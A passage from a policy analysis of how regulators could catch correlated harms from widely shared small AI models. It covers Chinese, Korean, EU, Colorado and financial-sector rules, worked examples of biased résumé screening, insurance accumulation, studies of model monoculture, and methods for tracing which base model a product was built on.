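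China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services open to the public, not to tools that a company uses only internally. Public services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities, regardless of their training compute or number of users. A product that calls a model already on the register goes through a simpler local registration and must display the model's name and number. This could help a regulator find products that share a base model, although China uses the system largely to control political content.

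South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses training compute to select models for safety duties, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A foreign AI company without an office in the country must appoint a local representative if it meets one of several size tests, such as averaging a million daily users in Korea. The representative gives officials someone to contact, but meeting the user test does not subject a company's small model to the safety duties, even if the model is widely used.

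The table applies four of these triggers to invented cases, assuming that companies must report user numbers once they have 5,000 users and that a model's reach becomes relevant at 1 million.

| Case | EU compute threshold | Monthly user reports | Digital Services Act | Registration of public services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small closed model in a search chatbot with 60 million EU users | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
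| Small open-weight model in 2,000 public apps with 4,000 users each | No | No | No | Yes |
| Small model that 50 employers use to screen 2 million applicants | No | No | No | No |
| Model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP that 5,000 researchers use privately | Yes | No | No | No |

Lowering the reporting threshold to 1,000 users would cover the second case, but all 2,000 companies would then have to report monthly so that the regulator could find one model. Cloud companies could provide some of the information instead, if they know which open-weight models their customers run. Neither approach would find the hiring model, because very few people use it and the public never uses it directly. To find it, a regulator would have to start from the employers' decisions.

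## Oversight of uses, suppliers and whole sectors

A regulator who starts from employers' decisions can examine each employer's tool, the companies that supply the tools, or the whole hiring market. Some of this oversight already exists in law and supervision, mostly in finance. An invented case helps test the third and fourth premises of the argument against relying on thresholds alone: that existing rules leave such harms largely unaddressed, and that other oversight could address them at tolerable cost.

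Suppose 500 vendors sell résumé-screening products, all fine-tuned from one open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Each vendor sells to 20 employers, and each employer receives 1,000 applications a year. The base model undervalues people who have taken a career break, who make up 3% of applicants, and fine-tuning has not removed the flaw. The products recommend 50% of applicants for interview, but only 40% of equally suitable applicants with a career break.

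An employer would have about 30 such applicants and would see 12 of them recommended instead of 15. Chance alone often causes a difference that large, so the employer could not detect the flaw. A vendor that pooled its customers' records would see 240 recommendations instead of 300, which is too big a gap to be chance. But the vendor would have to think to check career breaks, and it would not know that 499 competitors had the same problem. Across all the vendors, 30,000 people a year would miss out on a recommendation.

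### EU rules on high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications as high-risk, whatever the size of the model inside it. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment among the stand-alone uses, so the 500 vendors face the earlier date.

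The vendor has most of the duties. It must check its training data for bias, test the product's accuracy, keep technical documentation and register the product in an EU database. The employer must assign trained people to oversee the product, keep its logs and tell applicants that it uses the product. National market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and order the vendor to correct or withdraw the product.

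These powers are strong, but they apply to one product at a time. The documentation must describe any pre-trained components, so an authority that opened one vendor's file should find the base model named there. But the vendor does not have to name the base model in the EU database, so the authority could not use the database to find the other 499 products. It would have to request their files one by one, from vendors that might be spread over 27 countries. The Act also exempts developers of free and open-source models from giving downstream companies technical documentation, unless the model has systemic risk as the Act defines it.

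A bias test might miss the flaw too. Career breaks are not in themselves a protected characteristic, although women take more of them. If 5% of female applicants and 1% of male applicants had taken one, the products would recommend 49.5% of women and 49.9% of men. They would pass almost any test that compared women with men.

### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado repealed its earlier AI act in May 2026 and replaced it with a narrower law focused on disclosure. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the duties apply, regardless of the model's size, when a tool's output "materially influences" a decision about employment, credit, housing, insurance,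 health care, education or public services.

Vendors must tell employers about the tool's intended uses, known limitations, training data and any material updates. Employers must tell applicants that they use the tool. Within 30 days of a rejection, they must explain the tool's role and how to ask for more information, including the tool's name, version and developer. A rejected applicant can correct factual errors in the personal data used and ask for a human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

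The human review could help someone whose career break counted against them. But an applicant rejected by five employers might receive the names of five products from five vendors without being told that all five share a base model, because the law does not require anyone to name it. The base model's developer would probably have no duties under the law, which excludes companies that have no actual knowledge that someone else has built their component into a screening tool.

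Argento, Gordon and Wang explain in *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law* that only the attorney general can enforce the law, so rejected applicants cannot sue under it. If a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix it before taking action, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. This works well enough for a missing notice but is less useful for the flaw in the example, because 30,000 people would still miss out even if every vendor and employer fully complied with the disclosure rules.

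### Evidence from one hiring vendor

Hiring data confirm that the level of analysis matters. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and an algorithm for each position decided whether to recommend them. On average, the algorithms did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers treated these as rejections because employers received too many applications to review them all.

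US guidelines treat a selection rate below four fifths of the most selected group's rate as a possible sign of discrimination, if the difference is also statistically significant. Across all applications, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of the positions with enough data fell below this threshold for Black applicants. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to these positions.

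Pooling the data hid the problem in this study, but it is the only way to detect the one in the résumé-screening example. A regulator therefore needs records detailed enough to examine both together and separately.

Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation. If every position had rejected people independently at the average rate, the figure would have been about 0.016%. That comparison is too simple, because some positions were stricter than others, but the researchers' own analysis also found that more people were rejected by every position than chance would produce. When the researchers ran every applicant through every algorithm, each person received a recommendation from at least one, so by the vendor's own standards nobody was unsuitable for every position.

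The cause is less certain. The vendor stored each applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so a person who played badly once took the same results to the next employer. Some algorithms also served several companies. Bommasani and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, where rejections were close to independent. But such experiments use fictional applicants who are much alike on paper. Real people differ in ability, and this alone would make some of them fail repeatedly.

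The third premise is only partly true. From the end of 2027, EU law will cover the use of small models in hiring and give authorities real power to correct it. But when many employers reject someone for the same bad reason, the rules don't address the shared cause or the harm to that person.

### Rules for critical suppliers

Financial regulators already supervise some companies because many banks depend on them. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of their contracts for IT services. The three European supervisory authorities use the registers to designate critical providers, based on how many important firms rely on a provider and how easily they could replace it. A lead overseer can then demand documents, inspect the provider and recommend changes. If the provider does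 not act on the recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using it.

The first list of critical providers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies. They included the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also host AI models, but no company that mainly develops models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. So when a bank uses a model through one of these clouds, supervisors might oversee the cloud provider but not the model's developer.

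The UK's critical third parties regime began in January 2025. The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, and the financial regulators can then set resilience standards for them, require tests and incident reports, and give them directions. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers and urged it to designate major AI and cloud providers.

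Both regimes would be suited to a loss of access like the one in June 2026, when the US order cut off most foreign users of Claude Fable 5. A supervisor could ask the developer how it would warn customers, and ask each bank how it would manage without the model.

These rules suit the résumé-screening case badly, partly because hiring is outside finance. They would also work badly if 500 banks had built their loan-screening tools on the 8-billion-parameter model. The banks would have downloaded a file, with no contract and no continuing service. DORA's registers record contracts and chains of subcontractors, so the model might not appear in any of them. Even if a supervisor found out about the model and designated its developer, a corrected version would not replace the banks' copies. Nobody can switch those copies off, so the main risk is that they are all wrong in the same way, and rules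 about continuity of service do little about that.

### Testing a whole sector

Economists call the supervision of individual banks microprudential and the supervision of the banking system as a whole macroprudential. Suppose 50 banks each tell a supervisor that they would raise cash in a crisis by selling £1 billion of the same bonds. Each plan is sound by itself, but if all 50 banks sell in the same week, the price collapses and none of them raises what it expected.

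The Bank of England tested the second kind of problem in its system-wide exploratory scenario, completed in November 2024. It gave about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms the same ten-day market shock and asked what each would do. It then told the firms what conditions their combined actions would create and asked again. Some firms had counted on borrowing that the banks did not intend to provide.

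Financial authorities have begun to apply this thinking to shared AI models. In *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a common weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 countries, had given a similar warning about correlated trading and lending. Its October 2025 follow-up, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring and lacked good data on which suppliers firms depend on. These publications identify a plausible risk but do not measure its size.

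A similar test for résumé screening could have four steps:

1. The regulator draws a random sample of 50 products and asks each vendor for its base model.
2. It sends every product the same 2,000 pairs of résumés. The two résumés in a pair are identical except for one feature, such as a career break.
3. It counts how often each product marks down the same person, and how many people every product rejects.
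4. It announces an imagined shock, such as a serious fault in the base model, and asks vendors and employers what they would do. It then combines the answers and asks again.

The second step would find the flaw easily if career breaks were among the features tested, because each product would be tested on 2,000 people with a break, while an employer sees only 30 in a year. The final step might show that 300 of the vendors planned to switch to the same rival model, which would replace one shared dependence with another, or that thousands of employers expected to hire temporary recruiters from the same agencies.

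Screening 4,000 résumés with each of fifty products would produce 200,000 decisions and cost $2,000 at a cent each. Staff, realistic résumés and legal access would cost far more, but probably still much less than examining 500 vendors separately. This low cost supports the fourth premise, but an important gap is that hiring has no equivalent of a central bank. EU authorities could test products under the AI Act, but nobody is responsible for finding out what happens when the products all fail together. Tests would also miss any flaws their designers didn't think to check for.

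### How insurers limit losses from one cause

Insurers have a financial reason to look for shared failures. Suppose an insurer covers 100 of the 500 vendors for up to $1 million each, and each has a 2% chance of a full claim in a given year. The insurer expects two claims a year. If claims are independent, there will be more than seven only about once in a thousand years, so $7 million would nearly always be enough. But if one flaw in the base model leads to full claims against all 100 vendors, the insurer owes $100 million.

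Insurers call this accumulation and limit it by capping what a policy pays, buying reinsurance, excluding certain causes, and restricting how much cover they sell against any one event. An insurer willing to lose $20 million from a single base model could cover only 20 of the vendors at these limits. To apply that rule, it would have to ask every customer which model its product uses, and it could learn of the dependence from their answers before any regulator did. The insurer could also charge less to a vendor that tests for inherited faults.

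Some insurers have chosen exclusions instead. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from their policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. An executive at the broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

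These moves show that some insurers take correlated failure seriously, but they are little evidence of how likely it is, because an insurer may exclude a risk when it lacks the data to set a price. Verisk's exclusions are also optional and apply to general liability policies. A rejected applicant's claim would more often fall under an employer's cover for employment disputes or a vendor's cover for professional errors. WR Berkley's exclusion was broader and extended to cover for professional errors.

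Exclusions also remove the insurer's reason to ask about base models. If every insurer excluded AI, vendors would carry the risk themselves, and small ones might go bankrupt before compensating anyone. Insurance is also limited because it depends on legal claims. Most people with a career break would never learn why they were rejected, so the 30,000 missed recommendations might lead to hardly any claims.

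### When a mixture of models helps

A regulator could instead try to prevent the dependence, for example by limiting how much of a market may rely on one base model. This would help only if different models fail on different people. Software engineers once made a similar assumption, that programs written by different people would fail on different inputs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with AI agents. In the original, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a version of the same missile-defence program. Every version worked on more than 99% of a million test inputs, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten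 times as many as independence would predict, and eight versions failed together on two of those inputs. Some programmers had made the same mistake in geometry, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

Running one AI model several times gives even less variety. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents using the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone, a difference within the margin of error.

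Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, worked out mathematically when extra models do help. They considered several decision-makers whose models learn from data, and asked how likely it is that all the models misjudge the same person. If each of k models has its own independent dataset and a chance q of misjudging that person, the answer is simple:

chance that all k models fail = q^k

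With q at 20% and five models, this is about 0.03%. The difficulty arises when all the models learn from one dataset, because the result then depends on why they make mistakes.

One cause is missing data. Suppose 1 in 10,000 suitable applicants has an unusual qualification, and the vendors share a dataset of 10,000 people. The chance that nobody in it has the qualification is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. Then none of the models would be trained on data about such people, so a hundred models would be no better than one. To reduce the chance to 1%, the vendors would need about 46,000 people in the dataset, 4.6 times as many. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case no learning method can avoid this kind of increase.

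The other cause is randomness in training, such as the random numbers a model starts with. If most starting points lead to the right answer for a person, retraining from new ones will probably produce at least one model that gets that person right. Cohen and colleagues proved this for methods whose answer about a given person depends mainly on the starting point and rarely on the sample of data. Suppose 10% of training runs produce a model that misjudges a person, and changing the dataset while keeping the starting point changes the answer at most 1% of the time. Then the chance that five runs all fail is below 0.25% for at least 90% of datasets, though the theorem gives no bound for the rest.

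Such methods need a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues think it is usually more efficient to split the data and train each model on its own part. Each model then learns from less data and will tend to be less accurate, but in some settings two of these weaker models still fail together less often than two copies of one model trained on everything. The proof of this result assumes that some rule of the kind being learned gets every case right. That assumption fits hiring poorly, because even experts disagree about who is suitable.

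A shared base model also makes it more likely that every vendor misjudges the same person. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a base model is sound and products built on it misjudge a certain applicant 5% of the time, and a 10% chance that it has a blind spot and they misjudge her 95% of the time. Each vendor's average error rate for her is then 14%, whether or not the vendors share a base model. If five vendors used independently trained base models, all five would misjudge her about 0.005% of the time. If they shared one base model and fine-tuned it independently, all five would misjudge her 7.7% of the time, about 1,400 times as often.

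### What diversity costs in accuracy

Using several models instead of one can reduce shared errors, but it usually means giving some people a worse model. In *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, Belgaid (2026) calculated this trade-off for farms. If many farms use one model and it recommends too much nitrogen, they all apply too much in the same year, and the combined excess may do more damage than scattered mistakes would. Spreading farms across different models does not improve the advice any one farm gets, because each farm still uses only one model.

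With many users, moving a few of them from the best model to the second best reduces total harm in Belgaid's model if:

weight on shared harm > (r₂ − r₁) / [2(s − c)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the expected squared errors of the best and second-best models, s is the part of the best model's error that all its users share, and c measures how much the two models' shared errors coincide. Suppose the second model's error is 10% larger and a quarter of each model's error is shared. If the shared errors are unrelated, a weight of 0.2 is enough to justify mixing. The weight must exceed 0.42 if the correlation between them is 0.5, and about 3.6 if it is 0.9.

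Belgaid applied the method to five cereal crops in Morocco, using the three most accurate models for each. A version that let the average error rise by at most 10% reduced the modelled harm by between 11% and 42%, and the best model still served more than 80% of farms for four of the five crops. Giving each model an equal share of farms raised the average error by between 23% and 99%, exceeding the limit for every crop. When Belgaid assumed a correlation of 0.5 between the models' shared errors, the limited version reduced harm by only 1% to 16%, and at 0.95 the reduction almost disappeared.

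These percentages depend on a weight of 20 for shared harm and a share of common error, both of which Belgaid assumed rather than measured. They also concern fertilizer, where errors add up across farms, whereas a rejected applicant is harmed even if the total error is small. The useful qualitative result is that a small amount of variety can have a fairly small downside, equal shares can have a large one, and neither helps much if the models make the same mistakes.

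Language models may well be in that last group, as Kim and colleagues' résumé ratings and Ross and colleagues' trading experiments suggest. A rule capping each base model at a fifth of the résumé-screening market could therefore force many vendors onto less accurate models that make much the same errors. It would make more sense to require variety only after a test like the one above has shown which models fail on different people.

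An employer could also add variety itself by using two products and having a recruiter read every résumé that either recommends. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, and each product misses 10% of the suitable applicants and wrongly recommends 20% of the rest. With one product, the recruiter reads 340 résumés and misses 20 suitable people. With two products whose errors are independent, the recruiter reads 486 and misses two, so reading 146 more résumés finds 18 more suitable people. If the two products shared a base model and made identical mistakes, the employer would pay for the second product without finding any more suitable people.

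### Registers, tracing and incident reports

Every tool described so far works better if someone knows which products share a base model. Vendors are the easiest source of this information. The EU could add a field for the base model and its version to its database of high-risk systems, and Colorado could add the same details to the information rejected applicants may request. Maldonado wants to keep frontier laws separate from laws on uses, but says they should refer to each other where appropriate. A shared list of model names would make that easier. A public register could help attackers who have found a fault in one product to find others that share it, so authorities might keep part of it confidential.

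Some vendors will not know their product's full ancestry, especially if they started from someone else's derivative, and a few may lie. Researchers are developing ways to check. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compare a model with a list of candidate ancestors. They give all the models the same unfinished sentences and measure how closely each candidate's continuations match the model's. If the best match is closer than chance would explain, they set that candidate aside as a likely ancestor and repeat the test on the others. They stop when chance could explain the best remaining match.

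In tests with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the method found both 96% of the time and returned 2.1 models on average. That would be accurate enough for most investigations, but the models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the true ancestors were always on the list. If a résumé-screening product returns only a score, an outsider could not see how its model continues a sentence, and the regulator would need the vendor to provide access to the model.

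*ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how strongly each word of a question influences a model's answer. In a test on 239 open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters, the method found 75.6% of the related pairs, and 83.6% of the pairs it reported as related were in fact related.

The second figure would be worse in practice, where unrelated pairs would outnumber related ones by more than the test's two to one. Suppose a regulator checked 5,000 products, of which 500 used the faulty base model. At the same error rates, the method would correctly flag about 378 products, miss 122 and wrongly flag about 330. One of the older methods in the same comparison found 95.6% of links, but only 66.2% of those it reported were real. That method may be the better choice for sending out warnings, since an unnecessary warning takes up a vendor's afternoon, while a missed one leaves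 the fault in place. Neither method is accurate enough to justify a penalty without further proof.

Incident reports need the same information. Suppose 200 of the vendors each receive one serious complaint about career breaks in a year. If the reports list only the products, an authority sees one complaint per product and has no reason to investigate any of them first. If the reports also list the base model, the authority can see that all 200 complaints involve the same one. Each report should give the exact version of the model and state whether the vendor fine-tuned or compressed it, because a fault may affect only some copies. The authority would also need a rough count of the decisions made with each model, because a widely used model would draw more complaints even if it were no more faulty than others.
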